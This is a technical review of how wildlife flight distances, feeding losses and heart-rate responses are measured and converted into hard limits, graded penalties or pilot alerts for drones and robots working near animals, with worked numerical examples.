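Most studies record only the distance at which an animal flees. Collop and colleagues also measured how much time feeding waders lost when disturbed on the mudflats of the Wash, a large bay in eastern England. Over three winters, pairs of observers approached birds of ten species 677 times, stopping when the target bird took off. One observer timed its flight and the delay between landing and its first attempt to feed, while the other watched the take-off point and later paced out the distance to it. The researchers added these times to the time the bird had spent alert to get the total time lost.

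The mean flight initiation distance (FID) was 89.7 metres, with a range of 5 to 570 metres. The table gives the mean for each species, from heaviest to lightest. The last two columns are calculated, not measured. The energy figures come from flight times and published energy equations, and the numbers of disturbances come from the time lost per disturbance and the feeding time that the tides allow.

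| Species | FID (m) | Time lost per disturbance (s) | Energy per flight, as a share of daily needs | Disturbances a day that remove 5% of feeding time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Curlew | 340 | 75 | 0.086% | 38–57 |
| Oystercatcher | 97 | 60 | 0.060% | 48–72 |
| Bar-tailed godwit | 84 | 47 | 0.068% | 61–92 |
| Grey plover | 132 | 58 | 0.085% | 49–74 |
| Redshank | 80 | 45 | 0.074% | 64–96 |
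| Knot | 72 | 44 | 0.084% | 66–99 |
| Turnstone | 32 | 33 | 0.059% | 88–132 |
| Ringed plover | 41 | 36 | 0.066% | 80–120 |
| Sanderling | 25 | 27 | 0.057% | 108–162 |
| Dunlin | 44 | 32 | 0.080% | 90–135 |

The curlew's figures show how the last column works. On some tides the birds can feed all day and night, and 5% of 24 hours is 4,320 seconds. At 75 seconds each, about 57 disturbances would use that up. On the largest tides, high water leaves the birds only about 16 hours to feed, so the number falls to 38.

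Birds that fled from farther away also tended to fly for longer and lose more time, so FID carries some information about how much a disturbance affects them. But species differ much more in FID than in the time or energy they lose. A curlew flees at nearly 14 times the distance of a sanderling, yet it loses less than three times as much feeding time, and its flight uses about one and a half times as large a share of its daily energy. Judging by these figures, a penalty proportional to FID would greatly overstate how much worse it is to disturb a curlew than a sanderling.

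Some species can make up lost feeding time more easily than others. Redshanks, knots and dunlins spend 90% or more of the available winter daylight feeding, so they have little time to spare, while curlews spend 50 to 80%. Birds of all kinds also fled at shorter distances in colder weather. The theory predicts this, because a hungry bird has more to lose by leaving, but it means that FID falls when disturbance would harm birds most.

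Collop and colleagues concluded that people were probably not doing significant harm to wintering waders feeding on the flats. One of the researchers estimated that most of the Wash had only around three visitors a week, though the easily reached eastern site had more. The conclusion doesn't extend to birds resting at high tide, which may have to fly a long way to another roost. Husby cites an estimate that ten flights a day from a roost raise a knot's energy use by 4.5%, which is roughly five times as much per flight as on the Wash. The fieldwork also didn't record heart rate or stress hormones, which can rise in a bird that stays where it is.

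### Drones over Dutch breeding colonies

*Best practice guidance for recreational and professional drones near colonial breeding birds* (Velilla, Hijner and colleagues, 2025) gives drone designers distances measured with drones for seven species in the Dutch Wadden Sea. The researchers flew two types of drone, weighing 0.6 and 3.8 kilograms, towards ten colonies at 5 metres per second and at heights from 5 to 50 metres. All the flights took place in May and June 2021, before the eggs hatched.

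Some birds in a colony are always in the air, so the researchers first watched the colonies without a drone. On average, 1.1% to 8.8% of the birds were flying. The researchers therefore counted a drone flight as a disturbance only if more than 10% of the colony took off. By this definition, 111 of 1,492 drone flights (7.4%) caused a disturbance. The total appears to count a flight over a mixed colony once for each species.

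| Species | Flights causing disturbance | Mean FID (m) | Longest FID (m) | Recommended horizontal distance (m) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common tern | 16.1% | 68 | 173 | 170 |
| Sandwich tern | 16.9% | 78 | 158 | 160 |
| Black-headed gull | 5.6% | 26 | 126 | 110 |
| Herring and lesser black-backed gulls | 12.1% | 25 | 67 | 50 |
| Great cormorant | 0.5% | 6 (one case) | 6 | 50 |
| Spoonbill | 0% | – | – | 50 |

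The FIDs in the table are diagonal distances, which combine the drone's height with its horizontal distance from the colony. The paper's abstract gives an FID of over 160 metres for black-headed gulls, but its results give 126 metres. Velilla and colleagues recommend flying at 50 metres or higher, since disturbance generally became less common with height. The two drones did not differ significantly in how often they disturbed the birds.

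Small birds were the most sensitive here, the reverse of the pattern on the Wash. The terns reacted from farthest away, while the much larger cormorants and spoonbills hardly reacted even to a drone 5 or 10 metres up. Velilla and colleagues suggest that smaller birds have more enemies in the air. If so, a ranking of species by their fear of walkers could mislead someone planning drone flights.

The 7.4% figure probably understates the risk to terns. After a disturbance, the pilots usually tested only greater heights, so the most sensitive colonies had fewer of the low flights most likely to scare them. The 10% threshold also excludes smaller reactions. In a colony of 1,000 birds, 100 could take off without the flight counting as a disturbance. The researchers measured the drone's distance to the nearest edge of the colony, so they didn't know how far it was from the birds that flew. These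 distances are therefore not equivalent to those from the Wash, where observers followed one bird at a time.

### Using the whole curve instead of the mean

Husby measured FID for 1,075 flocks of waterbirds in central Norway and found that a path 50 metres from where waders feed, which is about the average distance at which they flee, would still scare away nearly 40% of them.

Keeping people at the mean flight distance can still leave many flocks disturbed. Suppose ten flocks flee when a person comes within 10, 15, 20, 25, 30, 40, 60, 80, 100 and 120 metres. A few timid flocks raise the mean to 50 metres, but four of the ten flee from a person who is farther away than that. For no more than two of the ten to flee, people would have to stay more than 80 metres away.

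Husby therefore recommends drawing a curve of the proportion of flocks that flee at each distance. The manager decides what proportion is acceptable and reads the distance from the curve. In Norway, 20% of wader and gull flocks had fled by the time a walker was about 75 metres away. For diving ducks and mergansers the distance was 120 to 140 metres, and for swans, geese and dabbling ducks it was 190 to 270 metres. For rare species, Husby would set the acceptable proportion at or near zero. The curve would also be more useful than a mean distance to a robot's controller, because it gives the chance of disturbance at every distance.

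The hawk data have an even longer tail. The median FID was 74 metres and the mean 130, but 5% of the flights began at 450 metres or more, and one hawk left its nest when the researchers were 950 metres away. These figures exclude nearly half of the 1,377 approaches, in which the hawk did not fly, often because the researchers could see what they needed from a distance and turned back.

Nordell and colleagues kept them in the analysis by borrowing a method from survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. If Nordell's team turned back at 200 metres with the hawk still on its nest, they recorded only that it had not flown by 200 metres, without assuming what it would have done at 100. Only 3% of the recorded flights began beyond 500 metres. The team concluded that a 500-metre limit would prevent nearly all flights caused by brief,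 low-level disturbance, and that Alberta's 1,000-metre limit was too cautious for such cases.

### From distances to buffer zones

A buffer zone is an area around animals that people should keep out of. Goodship and Furness suggested buffers for 65 protected bird species in a review for NatureScot, Scotland's nature agency. They stress that FID and alert distance are measurements, while a buffer is also a policy choice that depends on how rare the species is, what other pressures it faces, and how much disturbance people will accept.

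They first collected published distances in a database and graded each species' sensitivity. A longest recorded distance above 500 metres suggested high sensitivity and one below 50 metres suggested low sensitivity, but they adjusted the grade where written descriptions of the birds' behaviour suggested a different one. They also graded the evidence, counting it as robust only if it included at least 15 records covering at least four kinds of disturbance, and separately graded how well the records agreed. Finally, they suggested a range of distances, taking account of earlier recommendations and leaning towards caution.

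The evidence for curlews outside the breeding season is robust, and the suggested buffer is 200 to 650 metres. The evidence for short-eared owls is much weaker. Their longest recorded flight initiation distance was 60 metres, from a helicopter in Alaska, and there were no measurements for walkers. The suggested buffer is still 300 to 500 metres, because experts in an earlier survey had put the upper limit there. A penalty that used this figure would be based on expert opinion rather than measured flight distances.

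Goodship and Furness list 23 of the 65 species as data gaps, including the peregrine falcon, the hen harrier and the barn owl. For 16 species with little data, they added records from relatives with similar habits, such as the bald eagle for the white-tailed eagle. They gave each species general buffers instead of separate ones for walkers, boats and drones, because there were rarely enough comparable records to tell these apart.

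Husby is more sceptical of using distances measured elsewhere. One database holds 34,775 FIDs for 650 species, but its values are generally much lower than those from Norway, probably because it includes birds in city parks that are used to people. He recommends measuring at each site, with the kind of disturbance expected there, and using published figures only when that isn't possible.

The Scottish review had no measured distances for the Sandwich tern and suggested a buffer of at least 200 metres. The Dutch flights have since given distances of up to 158 metres for drones, but they don't show how close a person could walk.

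## Turning an animal's response into a cost for a robot

A robot's controller needs a number it can calculate while the robot is moving. Engineers have tried several ways of deriving such a number from an animal's response. One group fitted a curve to the hiding behavior of reef fish, another gave a filming drone forbidden zones and a penalty for coming close, and a third used a computer to monitor a herd and warn the pilot.

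### A curve for hiding fish

Cai and colleagues wanted to know how far an underwater vehicle should stay from fish that shelter in coral. They assume that the fish move closer to shelter as the vehicle approaches, and that this movement follows a logistic (S-shaped) curve:

f(x) = L_hide + (L_control − L_hide) / (1 + e^(−k(x − x₀)))

Here x is the vehicle's distance from the shelter, and f(x) is the fish's expected distance from the shelter. This expected distance is L_control when nothing disturbs the fish and L_hide when the vehicle is very close. The fish have moved halfway from L_control to L_hide when the vehicle is at x₀, and k sets how abruptly they react.

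A smooth curve has no obvious point at which flight begins, so somebody has to choose one. Cai and his co-authors define the flight initiation distance (FID) as the vehicle distance at which the fish are at a fraction α of their undisturbed distance from shelter, so that f(x_FID) = α × L_control. Solving for the distance gives

x_FID = x₀ + (1/k) × ln[ (α × L_control − L_hide) / ((1 − α) × L_control) ]

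Suppose, with made-up numbers, that undisturbed fish stay 100 centimetres from the coral and hiding fish stay 40 centimetres from it, with x₀ = 3 metres and k = 2 per metre. If α is 0.9, the logarithm is ln(50/10), or 1.61, and the FID is 3.8 metres. If α is 0.99, the FID is 5.0 metres. The fish behave identically in both cases, so the FID depends partly on how cautious the researcher is in choosing α.

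The team filmed nearly 200 passes over four reefs and analysed 46 of them, from three reefs. Many of the others had murky water, bad light or too few fish. For each pass, they took the frame in which the vehicle was closest to a marker beside the coral, marked every fish by hand, and measured its distance from the coral. The p-values for the move towards shelter ranged from about 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁷⁰. These are probably too small, because the tests appear to treat each fish as a separate observation, although all the fish in one frame are reacting to the same pass.

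Over 19 passes at Booby Rock, the reef with the strongest response, the fish stayed closest to the coral when the vehicle passed less than 1.6 metres above the marker. Between 1.6 and 4.5 metres they still responded, but less, and extra height within that range made little difference. If this holds up, a vehicle would reduce disturbance more by rising from 1 metre to 2 than from 2 metres to 4.

A single camera can't measure distances precisely, so the researchers fitted their curve to time along the vehicle's path instead. The FIDs were 13.0 seconds for low passes and 16.2 seconds for high ones. The fish moved less when the vehicle passed higher, but they seem to have hidden earlier, perhaps because they could see it more easily. A controller can't use these figures without the vehicle's speed. Thirteen seconds is 2.6 metres at 0.2 metres per second, and 6.5 metres at 0.5 metres per second.

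The undisturbed distance is also doubtful, because the vehicle never left. The "control" frames come from the periods of at least a minute after each pass when it waited about 4 metres from the marker. With the made-up numbers above, fish would still be slightly wary at that range and would stay 93 centimetres from the coral, not 100. Taking 93 as the undisturbed distance and finding 90% of it on the same curve would give an FID of 3.5 metres instead of 3.8, which would let the vehicle come too close.

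### Forbidden zones and graded costs in CineWild

Pueyo and colleagues built distance from the animal into the flight controller of their filming drone. Every 0.4 seconds, the drone plans its next five steps and chooses the movements and zoom with the lowest total cost. It may not come within a "safe" distance of the animal or, at close range, enter the animal's field of view, even if doing so would improve the film. For a simulated giraffe, the safe distance was 5 metres.

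Elsewhere the drone incurs a proximity cost, which depends on its distance d from the animal, the safe distance d_safe, and a longer "acoustic" distance d_ac, within which the drone's noise may disturb the animal.

| Drone's distance | Proximity cost, before the overall weight |
| --- | --- |
| Less than d_safe | 10w × (d − d_safe)² + C |
| From d_safe to d_ac | w × (d − d_ac)² + 1 |
| d_ac or more | e^(−0.5 × (d − d_ac)) |

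The constant C makes the first two parts meet. The first part matters only while the software is searching for a plan, because the hard limit rules out any final plan that enters the forbidden zone. In the giraffe simulation, d_ac was 20 metres. With w set to 1 for illustration, the cost is 101 at 10 metres, 26 at 15, 1 at 20 and less than 0.01 at 30. The cost therefore strongly favours retreating to 20 metres but only weakly favours going farther.

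The shape of this cost doesn't come from field studies. Nobody has shown that a giraffe is about four times as disturbed by a drone at 10 metres as by one at 15. The controller also uses acoustic distance as a stand-in for noise instead of calculating how loud the drone is.

The researchers compared CineWild with two other controllers. One had no welfare terms, and the other had a hard limit at 20 metres but no graded cost. Each controller filmed the giraffe ten times, starting 13 to 15 metres behind it.

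| Average over ten runs | CineWild | Hard limit only | No welfare terms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time closer than 20 m | 15.0% | 22.2% | 100% |
| Time within 1 m of the 20 m boundary | 9.7% | 90.9% | – |
| Mean distance | 23.5 m | 19.8 m | 10.9 m |
| Horizontal framing error | 17.0 pixels | 40.3 pixels | 17.9 pixels |
| Error in viewing angle | 27.2° | 26.8° | 10.9° |
| Acceleration (root mean square) | 0.11 m/s² | 0.21 m/s² | 0.15 m/s² |

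With only a hard limit, the drone backed away to 20 metres and then moved along the boundary, because 20.1 metres was as acceptable as 30. This leaves little room for error if the giraffe moves or the distance estimate is wrong. The graded cost gave the drone a margin of a few metres. The hard limit also led to poor framing, but this was partly because the drone started inside 20 metres. No plan could satisfy the limit there, and the camera stopped following the shot until the drone had got out.

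Keeping away from animals made CineWild slower to line up some shots. When the researchers asked for a side view, it took 53 seconds to get within 30 degrees of the right angle, compared with 19 seconds for the controller without welfare terms.

A second simulation shows that a distance limit can fail to keep a drone out of an animal's view. The drone had to film a stationary tiger from 10 metres in front, and the acoustic distance was only 8 metres, so the distance limit had no effect. A drone with only this limit spent 74.7% of the time in the tiger's view, compared with 2.5% for CineWild, which also had rules about visibility. A real tiger's view would be much harder to avoid, because its horizontal field of view exceeds 180 degrees, while the simulated tiger's was 37.5.

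The researchers also made the tiger turn suddenly to face the drone. CineWild moved the drone out of the tiger's view every time, after 10.7 seconds on average, but in 71% of the planning steps during the escape it couldn't find a plan that satisfied its limits. A separate rule then moved the drone to the left until CineWild could find one. Any robot with a hard limit needs such a rule, because an animal can walk or turn in a way that puts the robot in violation of the limit.

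Pueyo and his co-authors found that the weight on proximity hardly mattered. Raising it from 5 to 45 reduced the share of time the drone spent within the acoustic distance only from 23.8% to 22.0%. When they changed the acoustic distance to 10 or 30 metres, the drone moved to the new boundary. The weight probably mattered so little because the giraffe shots didn't specify a distance and the drone could zoom in instead of approaching. The weight on proximity would matter more for a robot that loses time or battery by keeping away.

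All the tests of autonomous flight were simulations. In the hardware trials, a human pilot carried out the movement commands and the animal was a lion puppet. The controller mostly kept to the distances it was given in these tests, but the 20-metre acoustic distance is a fifth of the horizontal distance at which real giraffes react. The controller has not yet been tested on living animals to see whether it disturbs them less.

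### Warning a pilot before the herd runs

A distance rule relies on how other animals behaved in the past. The drone system described by Kline, Katole and colleagues (2025), in *Edge-Native, Behavior-Adaptive Drone System for Wildlife Monitoring*, relies on the animals in front of the camera. Software finds each animal in the video and classifies what it is doing. The vigilance score is then

S = animals with their heads up / animals detected

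The pilot sets a threshold for the score. A yellow light comes on when the score reaches half the threshold, and a red light and a chime follow if it stays above the threshold for three frames, or a tenth of a second. The pilot then decides whether to carry on, pause or retreat. In the team's experience, the threshold should be about 0.5 for habituated herds near research stations and about 0.2 for herds that rarely meet people. If three zebras in a herd of eight raise their heads, the score is 0.375. This would turn the light yellow for a habituated herd and, if it lasted three frames, red for a herd that rarely meets people.

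The score is coarse for small groups. In a herd of four, one raised head gives a score of 0.25, which is above the threshold for naive animals. Zebras also raise their heads when nothing is wrong, so an ordinary glance could push the score over the threshold. Pilots could set the threshold above each herd's normal level, as Velilla and colleagues did for their bird colonies.

Kline's team tested the system on recordings of seven missions with zebras, giraffes and wild horses, using a threshold of 0.3. Pilots had flown three by hand, and a semi-autonomous tracking system had flown the other four. The animals fled in four of the seven missions, and in those the score crossed the threshold 22 to 91 seconds before the animals fled (51 on average). That would usually be long enough for a pilot to react. The team doesn't report how often the alarm would have sounded when the animals didn't flee.

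The researchers then simulated a pilot who responded to each alert with a five-second pause or retreat. The average duration of adverse behaviour fell from 14 seconds per mission under manual piloting to 1 second, and the share of usable video frames rose from 71.9% to 82.8%. But the simulation used recordings, in which the animals couldn't react to the simulated retreat. It assumed that retreating works, so the fall to 1 second is not evidence that it does. Kline and colleagues acknowledge that only live trials could show whether earlier action prevents flight or just delays it.

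Even if the assumption is right, the comparison with manual piloting overstates the benefit of the alerts. The semi-autonomous missions had no alerts, yet adverse behaviour lasted an average of only 0.3 seconds according to the paper's text, or 2 seconds according to its results table. These missions aren't a fair comparison either, because they were much shorter than the manual ones and three of the four took place at a conservation centre in Ohio instead of in Kenya. Still, their results suggest that much of the apparent improvement could come from how and where people flew the drones.

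The paper is also inconsistent about what the score counts. The main text gives a raised head a weight of 1, but the list of symbols in the appendix gives that weight to running. An alarm based on running would sound only when the herd was already fleeing, so anyone rebuilding the system would need to follow the main text.

### Choosing between limits, costs and alerts

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue for hard limits in the training of neural networks, and much of their argument applies to robots near animals. A fixed penalty weight sets an exchange rate between the task and the thing the designer wants to protect. It doesn't set the level of protection, so designers have to find a suitable weight by trial and error. In one example, the researchers wanted a network that used about half of its possible connections. They needed seven training runs with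 different penalty weights, while a method that worked with the limit directly could do it in one.

They also argue that limits make people more accountable. If a permit says that a drone must stay 170 metres from a tern colony, anyone can check whether it did, and a request to change the figure to 100 is plainly a request for less protection. An engineer who lowers a penalty weight may have the same effect on the terns while appearing only to tune the software. *OptArgus* (2026), which describes a system for finding mistakes in AI-written optimisation models, lists replacing a firm limit with a penalty as an error. Its example is a chemical tank whose contents must never fall below a safe level. If a penalty replaces that limit, the planning software may let the tank run low whenever this saves enough money.

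Whether this is a mistake depends on how much harm the disturbance could do. If one panic could make a rare bird abandon its nest, a limit seems right, since few films would justify that loss. If a gull merely stops feeding for a few seconds, it makes sense to weigh the interruption against the task, and Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties may suit such soft preferences.

To set the distance for a limit, Velilla and her co-authors recommend using the longest FID recorded, not the mean. For common terns, the longest is 173 metres and the mean is 68, so using the longest closes about six and a half times as much area around a small colony. The longest recorded distance also tends to grow as researchers make more flights, because each flight is another chance to meet an unusually nervous group. A graded cost is less sensitive to one extreme record because it can use the whole curve.

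An alert lets a person judge how much a disturbance matters, and that person may know that a mare has a young foal or that the herd met a lion that morning. An alert can also show that a distance measured elsewhere is wrong for this herd. But it needs an attentive pilot, and it comes only after the animals have begun to respond.

A robot that regularly works near wildlife will probably do best with a hard limit where the possible harm is serious, a graded penalty beyond that limit, and an alert for cases where the penalty curve is wrong.

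### A robot crossing a tidal flat

An invented example shows how a response curve and a penalty weight together determine what a robot does. A robot has to carry an instrument across a tidal flat where 50 birds are feeding. If it passes a bird at a distance of x metres, the chance that the bird flies off is

p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^((x − 100)/20))

Half of the birds fly away when the robot passes at 100 metres, and a bird loses one minute of feeding each time it does. The robot can take the direct route, which passes the birds at 60 metres, or one of two detours.

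| Closest distance | Chance that a bird flies | Expected feeding lost | Extra travel time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 m | 88.1% | 44.0 bird-minutes | 0 minutes |
| 120 m | 26.9% | 13.4 bird-minutes | 4 minutes |
| 200 m | 0.7% | 0.3 bird-minutes | 10 minutes |

The numbers are invented, but they are close to the averages for oystercatchers on the Wash, which are 97 metres and 60 seconds. The standard error that Collop and colleagues give for the distance implies a standard deviation of 36 metres, the same as the spread of the invented curve. Those birds fled from people who walked straight at them, though, and might react differently to a robot that passes to one side.

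The robot chooses the route with the lowest total cost:

total cost = extra minutes + λ × bird-minutes lost

The penalty weight λ is the number of minutes of the robot's time that somebody would give up to save one bird one minute of feeding. The best route depends on it:

| λ | Cost at 60 m | Cost at 120 m | Cost at 200 m | Best route |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 4.4 | 5.3 | 10.0 | 60 m |
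| 0.3 | 13.2 | 8.0 | 10.1 | 120 m |
| 0.6 | 26.4 | 12.1 | 10.2 | 200 m |

The first detour takes 4 minutes and saves 30.6 bird-minutes, so it becomes worthwhile when λ exceeds 4/30.6, or about 0.13. The longer detour takes 6 more minutes and saves another 13.1 bird-minutes, so the extension becomes worthwhile when λ exceeds 6/13.1, or about 0.46. A minute of the robot's time is worth between seven and eight bird-minutes when λ is 0.13, and about two when λ is 0.46.

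The designer can't learn from fieldwork which of these weights is right. More observations would give a better estimate of how many birds take flight at 60 metres, but not of how much the robot's time is worth compared with the birds'. A courier company and a reserve warden could agree on every measurement and still choose different routes.

Once somebody has chosen a weight, the measurements can change which route the robot should take. Suppose that λ is 0.3 and the birds turn out to be more timid, so that half of them take flight when the robot is 120 metres away instead of 100. The disturbance on the middle route would then be 25 bird-minutes, and the route's total would rise from 8.0 to 11.5. The longest route's total would be 10.3, so the robot should take that one instead.

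A hard limit removes the need for λ, but the manager still has to decide how much disturbance the robot's time is worth when choosing what percentage of birds the robot may cause to fly. By Husby's method, accepting 20% sets the limit at 128 metres, which allows only the longest route. Accepting 30% sets it at 117 metres, which lets the robot take the middle route and save 6 minutes.

A limit can also lead to a route that no weight would. Suppose a fourth route passes the birds at 100 metres, causes 25 bird-minutes of disturbance and adds 3 minutes. A manager who allowed at most 25 bird-minutes would choose it, because it is the quickest route within the limit. But no value of λ selects it. The 60-metre route has a lower total cost when λ is below 0.13, the 120-metre route does when λ is above 0.13, and both do when λ is exactly 0.13. Ramirez and his co-authors describe the general problem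 that a fixed weight can miss reasonable compromises when the trade-off curve is not convex, and the designer may not know whether it is.

The example also counts every lost minute equally, which could lead the robot to pass closer to the birds when they are most vulnerable. Suppose that on a freezing day, when hungry waders let people come closer, half of the birds fly at 80 metres instead of 100. The expected loss on the middle route falls from 13.4 bird-minutes to 6.0. With λ at 0.6, the robot would then switch from the 200-metre route to the 120-metre one.

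## Checking whether the response tracks harm

On the freezing tidal flat, the robot took a route closer to the birds because fewer of them would fly away. Whether that was a good choice depends on why they stayed. If a passing robot hardly affects them, they need little protection, but if they stayed because they must keep eating to survive, they may need more protection than any other birds on the shore.

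### Animals with nowhere else to go

Gill, Norris and Sutherland (2001), in *Why behavioural responses may not reflect the population consequences of human disturbance*, argued that an animal's decision to leave depends partly on how good the next site is, how far away it is, and how many competitors and predators live there. An animal may also have a territory or a high rank to lose by moving. They were objecting to an assumption conservationists have often made, that the species that keep farthest from people need the most protection.

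Gill and her co-authors consider four cases, which differ in how much harm an animal would suffer by staying in a disturbed place and how much suitable habitat there is elsewhere.

| Harm from staying | Other suitable sites | What an observer sees | Likely harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Many | Animals leave | Slight |
| High | Many | Animals leave | Limited, because they can escape |
| Low | Few | Animals stay | Slight |
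| High | Few | Animals stay | Severe |

Animals leave when there are many other sites and stay when there are few, whether staying would harm them a little or a lot. A penalty on departures would therefore be high for animals that can move to a nearby site with little harm, and close to zero for animals that are trapped and suffering.

Some species, such as wigeon, may get too much attention. These ducks strongly avoid people, and their numbers at a site can fall sharply when disturbance increases. But they graze on short grass, which is common, so moving probably does them little harm. A territorial bird that hunts moving prey could find it much harder to relocate. On British inland waters, numbers of pochard, tufted duck and goosander did not fall where people used the water for recreation, but Gill and colleagues suggest that these species could deserve as much concern as those that leave.

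Gill and her co-authors say "could" because their argument is theoretical. They show that departures can't reveal which animals are suffering, but not that the animals that stay are suffering. The same doubt applies to other responses, such as eating less or looking up more often. They do accept one use for counting departures. A manager who simply wants more birds on a particular lake should find out whether visitors drive them off it.

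### Feeding turnstones to see whether they flee

If Gill's argument is right, animals with more options should respond more strongly to the same disturbance. In *Behavioural responses to human disturbance*, Beale and Monaghan (2004) tested this on turnstones, small wading birds that winter on rocky shores. They used two sites 6 kilometres apart on the coast of East Lothian, Scotland. Birds were unlikely to move between the sites because sandy bays separated them.

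On three days in a row, the researchers scattered 450 grams of mealworms near the turnstones at one site at low tide. They approached the flock at the other site in the same way but left no food. On the fourth day they fed neither flock, and one observer walked along the shore towards each. After a break of a few days, the researchers swapped the two sites' roles. They completed three of these rounds in February and March 2002, which gave six comparisons between a fed flock and an unfed one.

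In all six comparisons, the fed birds took off while the observer was farther away than the unfed birds did. If feeding made no difference, the chance of all six going the same way would be 1 in 32. The fed birds also looked up for predators more often. They flew farther in five of the six comparisons, although the size of this effect differed between the sites, perhaps because one had more suitable rock to land on.

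The extra food was a substantial part of the birds' diet. In a trial at a third site, turnstones ate a mealworm about every 93 seconds. At that rate, a bird would eat 78 mealworms in the two hours before the tide covered the food, which would meet about 22% of its daily energy needs in winter. Beale's thesis also reports pecking rates, but its text and figures are inconsistent about whether fed birds pecked faster, so those rates are best ignored.

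Beale and Monaghan swapped the sites, so the difference is unlikely to come from one shore having more nervous birds. Learning to connect people with food should have made the fed turnstones let the observer come closer, so it doesn't explain why they fled sooner. The experiment's main weakness is that it was small, with flocks of 10 to 25 birds, and measured only responses. It shows that better-fed birds flee sooner from the same walker. It's reasonable to infer that the unfed birds had more to lose from an interrupted meal, but Beale and Monaghan didn't follow them to see whether fewer survived the winter.

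Oystercatchers change in a similar way as winter goes on. They need more energy while their feeding conditions get worse, so they spend longer feeding and have less time to make up for interruptions. Stillman and Goss-Custard (2002), in *Seasonal changes in the response of oystercatchers Haematopus ostralegus to human disturbance*, found that later in winter the birds came closer to a source of disturbance and returned sooner. By then they had also had months to get used to people, which could help explain the change. It can't explain the turnstone result, because Beale and Monaghan approached both flocks in the same way.

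### The heart rates of animals that stay

Beale's work on kittiwakes and guillemots compared disturbance with breeding success directly. In 2002 he followed 106 kittiwake nests and 241 guillemot nests at St Abb's Head, a Scottish reserve with up to 50,000 visitors a year. He estimated the human pressure on each nest as

pressure = N / D

where D is the distance from a viewpoint to the nest and N is the number of person-minutes that people spend at the viewpoint in an hour. Four people who stay for ten minutes make 40 person-minutes. Beale averaged the result over the two nearest viewpoints. The formula treats people as if they were predators, so that twice as many people at twice the distance seem about equally dangerous. Volunteers stood at some of the viewpoints, including a few that are normally closed, so the pattern of disturbance didn't depend only on where visitors chose to go.

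Kittiwake and guillemot nests under more pressure failed more often, after Beale allowed for laying date, cliff height and other features of the site. According to his statistical model, 8.5% more visitors would reduce the share of kittiwake nests that succeed from 42.5% to 29.4%, and halving the number of visitors would raise it to 95.6%. The second figure is hard to believe, and it casts doubt on the first. The model fits eight variables and at least eight interactions between them to only 106 nests, and Beale selected these terms from hundreds of candidates. The direction of the effect is more credible than its size, especially since both species showed it.

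The birds' behaviour gave little warning of these losses. Parents did leave their chicks unattended more often at the nests most exposed to people, but they did so less often on the busiest days. A comparison of nests would therefore suggest that visitors drive parents away, and a comparison of days would suggest the opposite.

Beale then measured heart rates at seven kittiwake nests while a person stood 20 metres away. In his later review, he reports that the heart rates of birds that responded could rise by 50% while their behaviour hardly changed. He estimates that this response made some kittiwakes use 7.5 to 10% more energy a day, and suggests that parents eventually abandon the nest when their reserves run low. This is plausible, but nobody has followed the same birds from a raised heart rate to an abandoned nest. The birds also differed greatly, so an average would hide the few most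 at risk.

Black bears can also look calmer than they are. The biologist Mark Ditmer and his colleagues flew small drones 18 times over four wild bears in Minnesota that wore GPS collars and had heart monitors. The bears' heart rates rose on every flight, but they visibly responded to only two, according to The Wildlife Society. One bear ran about 15 feet, then stopped and watched the drone, Ditmer told WGBH (2015). A penalty based on visible responses would have been zero for the other 16 flights.

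The largest increase in heart rate was in a mother bear with cubs, from 41 to 162 beats per minute. Science News' *A UFO would stress out a bear* reports that she moved nearly 7 kilometres over the next 28 hours, into a neighbouring female's territory. PBS reports that heart rates usually returned to normal in about ten minutes, though one took three and a half hours.

A raised heart rate is a response, but ten minutes of it may do a healthy bear very little harm. The review *Biologging and biotelemetry tools bridge behaviour and physiology* reports that when captive mule deer and mountain sheep were exposed to the noise of low-flying jets, their heart rates returned to normal within three minutes. *Bears habituate to the repeated exposure of a novel stimulus* reports that captive bears reacted less as drone flights continued. Some animals that look calm are in fact calm. *A colonial-nesting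 seabird shows no heart-rate response to drone-based population surveys* compared the heart rates of nesting eiders during drone flights with samples taken about two hours earlier, and found no response.

### When behaviour is good evidence

Blumstein, Fernández-Juricic and colleagues (2005), in *Inter-specific variation in avian responses to human disturbance*, accept that flight distances may not show what happens to a population. But they argue that managers often need to know how likely a species is to use part of a reserve when people visit it, and that behaviour is direct evidence of this.

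They also simulated ten birds feeding for 180 days in a park where up to 100 people a day walked along a path. The researchers varied how far away the birds noticed a walker, how close the walker came before they fled (the flight initiation distance, or FID), how far they flew and how long they waited before feeding again. The number of walkers and the distance at which birds noticed them explained about 98% of the variation in how much food the birds ate, while FID explained less than 5%.

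This seems to count against a penalty based on FID, but it partly reflects how the simulation worked. A bird lost five minutes of feeding whenever it noticed a walker, even if it didn't flee. The simulated birds also behaved the same way whether they were hungry or full, so the results can't settle the disagreement with Gill. Among 150 real species, the distance at which birds became alert was closely correlated with FID (r = 0.957), so the two measures would rank most species in a similar order.

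Beale criticises behavioural measures but recommends them for some comparisons. To find out which of two boat engines disturbs animals more, an observer can approach the same animals with each engine, in the same place and at the same time of day, while the animals are doing the same thing. Their hunger and their alternatives are then the same in both tests, so a consistently stronger response to one engine very likely means that it is more threatening. A designer can use the same method to choose between two propellers or two approach speeds. A robot can't use it to choose between two flocks, because the flocks may differ in hunger and alternatives.

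Other researchers suspect that biologists exaggerate the harm. In *Are negative effects of tourist activities on wildlife over-reported?*, Bateman and Fleming (2017) combined 102 studies, covering 99 species, that compared animals with and without tourists. They expressed each difference as Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation. They decided in advance which changes were good for the animal and gave those a positive sign.

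| Measure | Number of results | Average d |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flight initiation distance | 25 | +0.94 |
| Time spent feeding | 24 | −0.56 |
| Time spent resting | 13 | −0.68 |
| Heart rate | 5 | −0.68 |
| Body size and condition | 9 | −0.12 |
| Breeding success | 4 | −0.77 |

The original researchers interpreted 68% of their measurements as signs of a negative effect. By Bateman and Fleming's criteria, nearly a third of those measurements were positive. Bateman and Fleming conclude that researchers report too many negative effects.

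That conclusion depends a good deal on which effects they counted as positive and which as negative. They count a shorter FID as good for the animal because the animal wastes less energy fleeing. But trapped or hungry animals would also have a shorter FID. The results for breeding success, the measure closest to harm, are strongly negative, though there are only four.

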